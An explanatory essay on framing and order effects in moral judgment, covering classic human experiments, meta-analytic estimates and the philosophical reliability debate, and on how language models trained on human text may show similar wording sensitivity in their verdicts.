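# Framing effects and inconsistent moral judgment in language models

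## What is a framing effect, and how can a language model show one?

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by the way a case is described, when nothing morally relevant in the case has changed. Psychologists have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s, and researchers now look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72%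 chose Program A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose Program C.

Yet A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, because a one-third chance that everyone lives is a one-third chance that nobody dies. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), the same number as the sure option. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives may well prefer A to B, but should then also prefer C to D. Tversky and Kahneman compared this consistency to what we expect of eyesight, that the relative height of two mountains should not appear to reverse when the viewer moves. Researchers have since reported the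 effect in hundreds of papers, according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*.

Valence framing means describing the same outcome by its good side (lives saved) or its bad side (lives lost). An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which cases, evidence or answer options appear. Some psychologists use "framing effect" only for wording, but Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, also includes order, since neither one alters the case. Inconsistency across paraphrases is a looser notion, in which the verdict changes when a researcher rewrites a case without slanting it to either side. Valence framing tends to push people in a predictable direction, but changes between neutral paraphrases may have no consistent direction, in which case they look more like noise.

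### When two descriptions are the same case

A changed verdict is a fault only if the two texts are morally equivalent. Suppose one questionnaire labels the options A and B and another swaps the letters. The letters have no bearing on right and wrong, so a reader who chooses a different option after the swap is wrong at least once. Now suppose the second questionnaire adds that one of the 600 is the reader's own child. Many people think parents owe their children more than strangers, and a reader who answers differently may be judging well. Kinship with the victim is morally relevant context, a feature of the situation that may give a real reason to judge differently.

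Demaree-Cotton explains that someone who thinks an act is wrong is committed to thinking it wrong when a narrator tells the same story in a Scottish accent. If the verdict changes with the accent, one of the two verdicts is mistaken, even if an observer can't tell which. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) applied this principle in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier experiments. They excluded any experiment that altered the facts, such as how many workers were in danger.

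Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects* that two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information. A speaker who mentions a research team's success rate rather than its failure rate probably thinks highly of the team. A listener who then rates the team higher is responding to real information about the speaker's opinion.

In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the usual "proof by arithmetic" that the two wordings are equivalent works only if readers take the numbers as exact. In an experiment with a close copy of the problem, Mandel asked people how they had read the number in the sure option, and 64% answered "at least" while only 30% answered "exactly". Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so it was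 sensible for most of these readers to switch choices between the wordings. Only the "at least" readers showed the framing effect.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, added the word "exactly" to the options and still found a strong effect, with about 98 people in each condition compared with about 38 in Mandel's own test of that wording. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran the most thorough test of how much incomplete wording explains, giving 1,697 US adults many versions of such problems. When both halves of every option were spelled out (200 people saved and 400 not saved), participants took the gamble in 25.0% of choices when outcomes were described as gains and 34.9% when they were described as losses. With the usual incomplete wording, the figures were 23.8% and 47.5%. Full descriptions thus reduced the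 gap from about 24 points to about 10, so incomplete wording seems to account for more than half of the classic effect, and the remainder is harder to excuse.

Researchers who reword moral stories can't use arithmetic to show that two versions are equivalent. Demaree-Cotton doubts that changing the agent from "Jim" to "you" is irrelevant, since readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional passages, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions to see whether models' verdicts would change. They first excluded passages about events as serious as a death in the family, because a bereavement could plausibly excuse someone from ordinary duties. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large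 Language Models*, used a language model to produce nearly 30,000 altered versions of everyday disputes. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, are stricter. They argue that a changed verdict is no evidence of failure if readers may legitimately understand two paraphrases differently. They prefer to pair "They should" with "They should not", since anyone who agrees with the first statement has to reject the second. A person who thinks an act is permissible but not required can still reject both without contradiction, but this hardly mattered for the models they tested, as only one of the 198 hand-coded responses took that position.

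### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word that could come next in the text. When a prompt presents a dilemma and asks for A or B, the software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The answer shown is therefore one of many that the same prompt could have produced.

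A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives A 70% and B 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 89 to 11 at 0.4, the setting that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers A almost every time.

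The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes after a given alteration. It can count a small shift in probability and leave out a large one. A rewording that lowers the probability of A from 55% to 45% changes the model's most likely answer, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% does not, even though the shift is four times as large. Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same, so the flip rate needs to be compared with the noise floor, which is how often a model gives different verdicts when researchers rerun an identical prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every original case three times and found disagreement in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

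The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly human writing, and may well continue a moral question with another question. Post-training uses demonstrations, ratings or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Some assistants are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Finding where an inconsistency came from requires comparing these stages, which many experiments do not allow. For example, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models, all of which had already gone through some form of post-training.

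Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a model can be given each version of a question without any memory of the other. A person who has just answered the question about 200 survivors will remember it on reading about 400 deaths. Experimenters therefore usually show each version to a different group. McDonald and colleagues counted 86 studies that did so, against 19 that showed both versions to the same participants. Using separate groups doesn't show how any individual would answer both versions. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages are equally consistent with half of all people switching between frames and with 94% switching, 72% from the sure option to the gamble and 22% the other way.

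A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software feeds it the earlier text, and Scherrer and colleagues cleared that text before each question. A researcher can therefore ask the same model both versions afresh as many times as the budget allows, which is impossible with a person. If a researcher samples a model thirty times, the resulting percentage describes how one respondent's answers vary, whereas 72% in a classroom is a proportion of people, each of whom may hold a firm view.

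### Ways of asking, and where the cases come from

Most studies use forced choice, in which the researcher lists the permitted answers and the model has to pick one. The results are easy to count, but they are open to response-form bias, a pull towards an answer because of its word, label, printed position or role, whatever the case says. Yes-no bias is one variety: a tendency to give the same answer word to a question and to its reverse. Scherrer and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging. They put each scenario in three styles of question (choose a letter, repeat the chosen action, compare the two actions) and in both orders, which makes six forms, and computed

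$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} p(a \mid z(x))$$

where *x* is the scenario, *z*(*x*) is the same scenario in question form *z*, and *a* is one of the two actions. A model's stance is its leaning on a case once such averaging has removed the effects of the question's form. The result depends on which forms go into the average and how much weight each one gets, a choice that Scherrer and colleagues leave to the analyst.

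Each term in that sum is the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing *a*. These replies are too numerous to list, and some companies did not disclose the probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the terms by sampling five or ten answers per form at temperature 1. Shaw and colleagues could read the probabilities directly for short scenarios. For each letter, A or B, they added up the probabilities of the different ways of writing it, then averaged over both orders of the options.

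Forced-choice questions also produce verdicts from models that would otherwise hedge or decline. Scherrer and colleagues told reluctant models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. If a model still gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given form, they recorded a probability of 0.5, so their data don't distinguish refusal from indecision. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the responses and found that counting "agree" and "disagree" had overstated real endorsement by 38%.

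A rating scale can detect shifts too small to change a yes to a no. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton describes, the psychologists Haidt and Baron had people rate a car seller's lie from 0, "morally neutral", to 100, "the most immoral thing a person could do". The wording of the question also matters. Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of her survey of moral judgments because it asks people which programme they favour, not which is right.

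Free text is closest to how people consult chatbots, but each reply then has to be classified as a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a second model to sort the replies into five categories. When two people sorted 100 of the same replies by hand, they agreed only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was at fault. Some apparent changes of verdict in free text will therefore come from the sorting.

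Trolley dilemmas are one of a few main sources of cases. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and pulling a lever would send it down a side track, where it would kill one. An experimenter can describe pulling the lever as saving five or as killing one, without changing anything else. Trolley cases are also well suited to studying omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. But they are remote from ordinary life, and so famous that they almost certainly appear in models' training data.

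Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios. Language models drafted most of them, and the researchers reviewed those drafts. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as braking for a pedestrian. The other 680 are hard, such as a dying mother's request for help to end her life.

Longer and messier material comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit. Users describe a conflict from their own lives, so every post gives only one party's point of view. Commenters reply with one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the story needs more information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from early 2025, recent enough to lower the risk that the models had already seen them. Results from one source need not hold for another. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant passages shifted verdicts in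 a fairly predictable direction on short scenarios, but not on forum posts.

Human moral judgments shift with the wording and order of questions, by amounts that vary from case to case, and so do the judgments of models trained on human writing. Possible explanations are that the models learned the human pattern, that their answers are partly noise, or that there is no stable moral view behind their answers.

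## How far do wording and order move human moral judgment?

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave participants dilemmas such as the trolley cases, half of them in "kill" wording and half in "save" wording. The wording strongly influenced the answers, and people were more willing to act when they read the "save" version. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this literature, reproduces the options from a similar experiment that Petrinovich published in 1993. In one version, throwing the switch results in the death of one innocent person, and doing nothing results in the death of five. In the other, throwing the switch results in five people being saved, and doing nothing results in one being saved. Each version leaves some of the outcome unstated, as the disease problem does, but Demaree-Cotton notes that everyone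 who reads the trolley story knows that acting means five people live and one dies.

The effect may be less dependable than this suggests. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a later trolley experiment with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in people's choices.

Petrinovich and O'Neill also presented dilemmas in opposite orders. One series began with the switch case, followed by a case where scanning a healthy person's brain would kill that person but save five others, and then one where surgeons would take a healthy person's organs to save five patients. Participants rated their agreement with each action from −5 to +5. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) reanalysed the data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* and found that the switch case averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two cases hardly changed. The result is weak on its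 own, because only 59 people took part and the original analysis had found no significant order effect in this series.

Other experimenters have found the same pattern. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted turning the trolley when the switch case came first, but only 78% did when it came after the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. Acceptance of pushing the man hardly differed between the two orders (46% and 48%). Wiegmann and colleagues conclude that order effects run mostly one way: people who have just condemned an action also condemn a similar action that they would otherwise accept, but approving of the first action does not soften their view of the second. In their own experiment, which placed three intermediate cases between the switch and the push, 32% of participants said the trolley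 should not be turned when the switch case came first, and 68% said so when it came last. This shift is large, but the sample was only 25 people per order.

Haidt and Baron's 1996 experiment tested a more ordinary wrong, a lie told to sell a car. Nick is selling a 1984 car with 40,000 miles on it, and he knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000. When Kathy asks which year had the defect, he says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. Friendship may well be morally relevant, but whether it matters can't depend on which version someone reads first. The result also fits the one-way pattern, since people who had already condemned the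 lie to a friend were less willing to judge the lie to a stranger more leniently.

### The average across 146 experiments

McDonald and colleagues started from 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They pooled only valence framing, so their figures don't cover order. For experiments that showed each frame to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. The statistic is

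$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where the top line is the difference between the two groups' average answers and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. A *d* of 0.50 means that the frame moves the average answer by half of that spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in one group then scores higher than about 69% of the other group. If a researcher picks one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score about 64% of the time, where a frame with no effect would give 50%. For a yes-or-no question, the same effect is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% saying yes.

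This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, but those estimates should scatter evenly around the true effect. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with small effects were largely missing, and that many studies only just met the conventional threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for this with trim and fill, a method that adds hypothetical studies until the scatter is symmetrical. Adding 93 lowered the estimate to *d* = 0.22. At that size, if one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group scores higher about 56% of the time, and the yes-or-no split is closer to 55% against 45%.

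The pooled figure also depends heavily on one scenario. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions, such as a different catastrophe or number of lives. They counted decisions on behalf of other people as moral judgments, but under Demaree-Cotton's stricter definition, most of this evidence is about choice rather than moral judgment. The original disease problem produced a somewhat larger average effect than the other scenarios, 0.55 against 0.46. Only 25 effects came from scenarios with no lives at stake, and their average of 0.43 was not significantly different from the 0.51 for matters of life and death. Effects differed little between students and non-students.

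Other small influences on moral judgment have held up less well. Psychologists once reported that bad smells and other sources of disgust made people's moral verdicts harsher. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin that found these effects weaker than many psychologists claim. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reports results for disgust and cleanliness so lopsided that its author doubts the effect is real, but accepts that order effects probably are. The Experimental Philosophy Blog calls framing effects "very real" but says researchers need to revisit the view that all sorts of minor factors sway moral judgments.

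The evaluative word in the question also affects people's answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short stories and were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so someone can consistently call an act wrong but not forbidden. Two experiments may also get different results only because they use different words.

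### Does expertise or reflection help?

*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) studied whether framing affects professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist it because many of them teach the cases that psychologists use. The study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and one case of killing a person to stop the trolley, either by pushing him or by dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants also answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded as people saved and the other as people dying.

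On the first of these problems, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% when they described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. By a standard conversion, both gaps correspond to a *d* of 1.0 or slightly more, well above the average in the meta-analysis. With almost 1,400 respondents, the gaps are very unlikely to be due to small samples. The corrected average of 0.22 is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people react to the disease problem in its usual wording.

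The order of the cases also affected judgments. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They judged the two killings slightly less harshly after the switch case, with the average falling from 5.5 to 5.2 for the push case and from 4.8 to 4.3 for the trapdoor case. This suggests that order effects do not always run in the same direction. The share of participants who rated pushing and switching as equally bad or good was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when it came second. The order effect was at least as large among philosophers as among other participants.

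Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, but neither the framing effects nor the order effects shrank. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, changing the order raised the share who rated the two trolley cases as equivalent from 26% to 56%, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The specialists were not significantly worse, and the researchers warn against reading much into one of many subgroup comparisons, but there is no sign that specialising helped.

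Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider whether the experts were responding to a real difference in meaning, as in Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". They reply that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact, and that if Mandel is right, the same wording should have the same effect wherever it appears. But answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. This weakens Mandel's explanation without ruling it out, since some people may have repeated their first choice to look consistent.

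The evidence is less clear on whether order also changes people's principles. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 324 philosophers whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The philosophers had just judged pairs of cases that illustrate the difference. Of those who saw the side-effect cases first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the means cases first. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, with 59% of philosophers accepting the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other.

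### The argument that moral intuitions are unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his 2008 argument in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified unless we can infer them from other beliefs.
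2. Where framing effects sway moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects sway moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to know that this happens.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions are not justified unless we can infer them from other beliefs.

The second premise depends on the idea that opposite verdicts on the same case can't both be correct. The conclusion still allows people to have justified moral beliefs, but they would need arguments for those beliefs. An intuitionist could not justify the belief that turning the trolley is permissible just by saying that it seems obvious.

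Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second and third. She points out that eyesight is sometimes wrong too, yet few philosophers conclude that we are never justified in believing what we see. In her view, justification depends on how likely it is that changing only the frame would have led the person to an incompatible verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong needs to show that this probability is high, and she thinks he only assumes it.

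For the car-sale experiment, Demaree-Cotton subtracts 66% from 88% and infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of answering differently if the order had been reversed. Across the significant effects in her survey, the average chance was about 20%, leaving about 80% of judgments unaffected. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its probability of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for a belief to count as justified until someone produces a reason against it, though she admits she has no strong sense of where to draw the line.

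In the disease problem, 72% of participants who read about lives saved chose the sure option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. By the same method, the chance that a participant's choice depended on the frame is 50%. The largest difference in Demaree-Cotton's own table is 40 points. Her method also implies that the risk is unevenly spread. Of every 100 people who read about lives saved, 72 chose the sure option, and 50 of those 72 (69%) would have gambled if they had read about deaths. The other 28 would have gambled in either frame. Demaree-Cotton uses the overall average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are in.

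Framing can change a verdict without making it wrong. If someone says yes in one frame and no in the other, exactly one answer is correct, and they are equally likely to meet either frame, they will be wrong half of the time. A 20% chance that framing changes a verdict therefore produces a 10% chance of error, and a 50% chance produces 25%. Demaree-Cotton compares her 20% directly with the 45% threshold, which makes her position look weaker than it is on this point. People can also be wrong in both frames, for reasons that no framing experiment would detect.

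### Why subtraction gives only a minimum

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups' judgments is not the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. Subtracting one group's result from the other's hides differences between people, particularly because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

In the disease problem, some people might choose the sure option in both frames and some might gamble in both. Others might move with the frame, choosing the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. A few might do the reverse and move against it. Let *w* be the percentage who move with the frame and *e* the percentage who move against it. The 72% who chose the sure option in the first group consist of the people who always choose it plus *w*. The 22% in the second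 group consist of the people who always choose it plus *e*. Assuming that the two groups are alike, subtracting one from the other gives

$$w - e = 72 - 22 = 50$$

so the total percentage who change is

$$w + e = 50 + 2e.$$

Subtraction gives the right answer only if nobody moves against the frame (*e* = 0). But *e* can be as high as 22, because everyone who moves against the frame is among the 22% who chose the sure option in the second group. Each of the following populations would produce Tversky and Kahneman's results.

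| Always choose the sure option | Always gamble | Move with the frame | Move against the frame | Total who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 28% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 12% | 18% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| 0% | 6% | 72% | 22% | 94% |

In 2013, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that the same change in wording moved philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions. They asked people whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, and described the person with the gun as either "Jim" or "you". In Demaree-Cotton's table of the results, 53% of non-philosophers said that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% said so about themselves. Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for themselves. In an equal mix of the two groups, the averages would have been 31% for Jim and 27.5% for "you", a gap of 3.5 points that would have hidden shifts of 34 and 27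 points. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of person is morally irrelevant, but the average would hide the shifts either way.

### Asking the same people twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, showed both frames to the same people for four types of framing, because they argued that separate groups cannot show how common the effects are. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. The within-subject experiments in the meta-analysis had an average *d* of 0.67. For these experiments, McDonald and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of individual changes, not by the spread of answers. The 0.67 is therefore on a different scale from the 0.50 and does not mean that people shift more when they see both versions.

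Asking twice has its own problems, because people may simply repeat their first answer and because seeing two cases together can change how they judge them. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Sager and colleagues, reports the second effect from six studies with 719 participants. When people judged the actions separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, the ranking reversed. A within-subject experiment that puts both versions on the same page may therefore measure a different kind of judgment from one that separates them.

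People also change their answers when asked essentially the same question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others in six dilemmas. They asked them again six to eight days later, changing only the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. On average across the dilemmas, 49% of participants changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, where the smallest possible is 2. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed their view of at least one dilemma.

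People sometimes give different verdicts when they read the same text twice, which is the human counterpart of a model's noise floor. These random changes tend to cancel out when researchers compare group averages, but they add up when researchers count how many individuals changed their answer. If 20% of people give opposite verdicts in two frames, and 14% would have done so on reading the same text twice, most of those changes may have nothing to do with the frame. Comparing averages can miss people who are sensitive to framing, so a good within-subject experiment counts individual changes and includes a group that answers the identical question twice, to measure ordinary inconsistency.

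People may have good reasons to change their minds after a week, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round with 241 of the participants. Changes made for good reasons should last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again. Only about 19% of the earlier reversals came from people who said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would change. The researchers acknowledge that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may take an online questionnaire less seriously than a real decision.

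Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions, on which people have firmer views, than for strange dilemmas. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, offers a related test, though it measures change over time and not framing. He compared the dilemmas with a questionnaire of general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the area of morality, 13% to 20% of respondents reversed their position on a typical statement over about two and a half years, and 10% to 15% did over the following year. The statements were not obviously more stable than the dilemmas, although people have more opportunity to change their minds for good reasons in two years than in a week.

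McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable amount of unreliability depends on the stakes, and that even a small amount may be too much when a moral mistake could break up a family. That is a reasonable answer to Demaree-Cotton's 80%, but it doesn't justify distrusting every intuition equally. In the 2022 study, 20% of participants reversed their verdict on diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one, but only 8% did so on killing a patient for organs. In the order experiments, verdicts on the switch case also moved much more than verdicts on pushing a man to his death. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is strongest for cases like the switch, on which people are already divided.

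## What could a model learn from human judgments that shift with wording?

Training penalises a language model according to the probability it gave to the token that came next, usually by the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, the penalty is 0.47 bits if the model gave the token 72%, and 1.84 bits if it gave it 28%. The average penalty, known as cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states that the predictions should converge to the true probabilities with enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation.

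A language model assigns probabilities to the next word based on all the preceding text, including the frame. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A predictor that used only the last few words would miss the setting and might continue with a three-course menu. Likewise, if people answer differently after reading "200 people will be saved", a good predictor has to take those words into account. Training penalizes prediction errors the same way whether or not the words that help prediction are morally relevant.

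Suppose the training text contains many copies of the disease problem, half in each wording and each followed by one person's answer. As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% choose the sure option after reading about lives saved and 22% after reading about deaths. A matching learner reproduces this split. An averaging learner chooses the sure option 47% of the time under either wording. A scattering learner chooses it 72% of the time on half of the prompts and 22% on the other half, but which rate applies depends on an accidental detail, such as a comma, rather than on the frame.

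| Learner | Probability of sure option (lives saved) | Probability of sure option (deaths) | Average penalty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 72% | 22% | 0.81 bits |
| Averaging | 47% | 47% | 1.00 bits |
| Scattering | 72% or 22% | 72% or 22% | 1.21 bits |

Training therefore favours the learner with the framing effect. The averaging learner is the only consistent one, and it does barely better than a coin toss, which has a loss of exactly 1 bit. The scattering learner does worse than a coin toss because it is often confident for no reason. The averaging and scattering learners both average 47% in each frame, so a researcher would have to look at individual prompts to tell them apart.

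A model that matched the population's choice rates could still show a larger framing effect if it were sampled at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.4, its rate of choosing the sure option would rise from 72% to 91% in one frame and fall from 22% to 4% in the other, widening the gap from 50 points to 87. At temperatures near zero, it would choose the sure option almost every time in one frame and the gamble almost every time in the other. An exaggerated framing effect is therefore not evidence that the model learned human judgments inaccurately, unless the researcher sampled at temperature 1.

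### A crowd is not a person

When many people write the training text, the best prediction is a mixture of what each of them would write. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) expresses this as

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the text so far, *y* is a continuation, *f<sub>i</sub>* gives the probability that person *i* would continue in that way, and *g* is the weight on person *i* given the text. If 72 people in 100 always choose the sure option after a certain wording, the mixture is 72%. It is also 72% if every one of the 100 wavers and chooses it 72% of the time. Training text seldom shows the same person answering the same question twice, so disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person look alike to the learner.

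Disagreement between people often follows patterns that a single percentage doesn't show. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses a task in which annotators labelled examples and then judged one another's labels. Some annotators were persistently stricter than others, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. Most of the variation came from stable differences in how annotators read the task, rather than from random error around one correct answer.

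A model that samples from such a mixture can look erratic even if everyone it learned from held firm views. With the wording about lives saved, two answers drawn at temperature 1 would differ 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas a week apart, 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint. The comparison is rough because their dilemmas were different from the one about lives saved, but it suggests that a model that accurately reproduces a group's spread of answers would imitate any one member poorly.

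A model can also learn a framing effect from writers who have none, because the wording of a text changes which writers it is likely to have come from. For example, half of all writers might always approve of turning the trolley and half never approve. Supporters might describe it as saving five people in 80% of their texts and as killing one person in the other 20%, while opponents do the reverse. Approval then follows "saving five" in 80% of texts and "killing one" in 20%. The best predictor shows a 60-point framing effect, although no writer would change a verdict because of the wording. This problem arises because ordinary writers choose their own words, and psychologists avoid it by assigning frames at random.

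A model can also outperform the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (2024) describes models that learned chess by predicting the moves of players below a certain rating. At low temperature, such a model in effect takes a majority vote among the players, and it can play better than any of them because they make different mistakes. The same voting would remove random errors from moral answers, but not a framing effect that most people share, because the majority's answer changes with the frame.

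### Rival explanations and their predictions

If models have learned the human pattern from pretraining text, their verdicts should shift as people's do, towards the sure option when the text mentions lives saved and towards turning the trolley when it mentions saving rather than killing. Base models should already show these shifts. If the shifts appear only after post-training, they need another source, though it could still be human, since people write many of the demonstrations and supply many of the ratings. The shifts should also appear in newly written cases. On the disease problem itself, a model could be reproducing the results from memory, since books and papers print them with the problem.

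If models learn framing effects from human judgments, rewording should shift their answers most on the cases where it shifts people's answers most. This pattern would be weaker evidence of such learning than it seems, because almost any disturbance has its largest effect on close cases. For example, a bias that multiplies the odds of a yes by 2.7 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. People also shift more on cases that divide them, such as the switch case, so models could resemble people here for unrelated reasons. A fairer test would compare cases on which a model is equally undecided, to see whether rewording shifts its answers more on the cases where it shifts people's answers more.

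Noise would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, and they would vanish when researchers averaged over enough reruns and neutral rewordings. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a way to separate noise from persistent error in models' probability judgments. The law of total probability requires an event's overall probability to equal the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance. The residual *r* is the amount by which a model's answers miss this. The researchers asked for the probabilities in three wordings and modelled each residual as

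$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the persistent inconsistency on item *i*, and *e<sub>ik</sub>* is the noise that wording *k* adds, with variance *σ*². Averaging three wordings still leaves noise with a variance of *σ*²/3, which they subtract.

The same arithmetic applies to moral verdicts if *r* is the difference in the probability of a yes between two frames. If noise typically moves that difference by 12 points, it will move an average over three rewordings by about 7 points (12/√3) and an average over 36 by 2. A real framing effect of 10 points on a single case would therefore be hard to detect with three rewordings and easy to detect with 36. If the differences are only noise, *μ* should be close to zero.

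Response-form bias is systematic, so rerunning the prompt does not remove it. For example, a model biased towards the letter A will favour whichever action is labelled A. People probably show much less of this bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) mentions two biases of this kind that researchers have found only in language models. Swapping the letters or reversing the question exposes the bias, because the model's apparent moral view reverses too.

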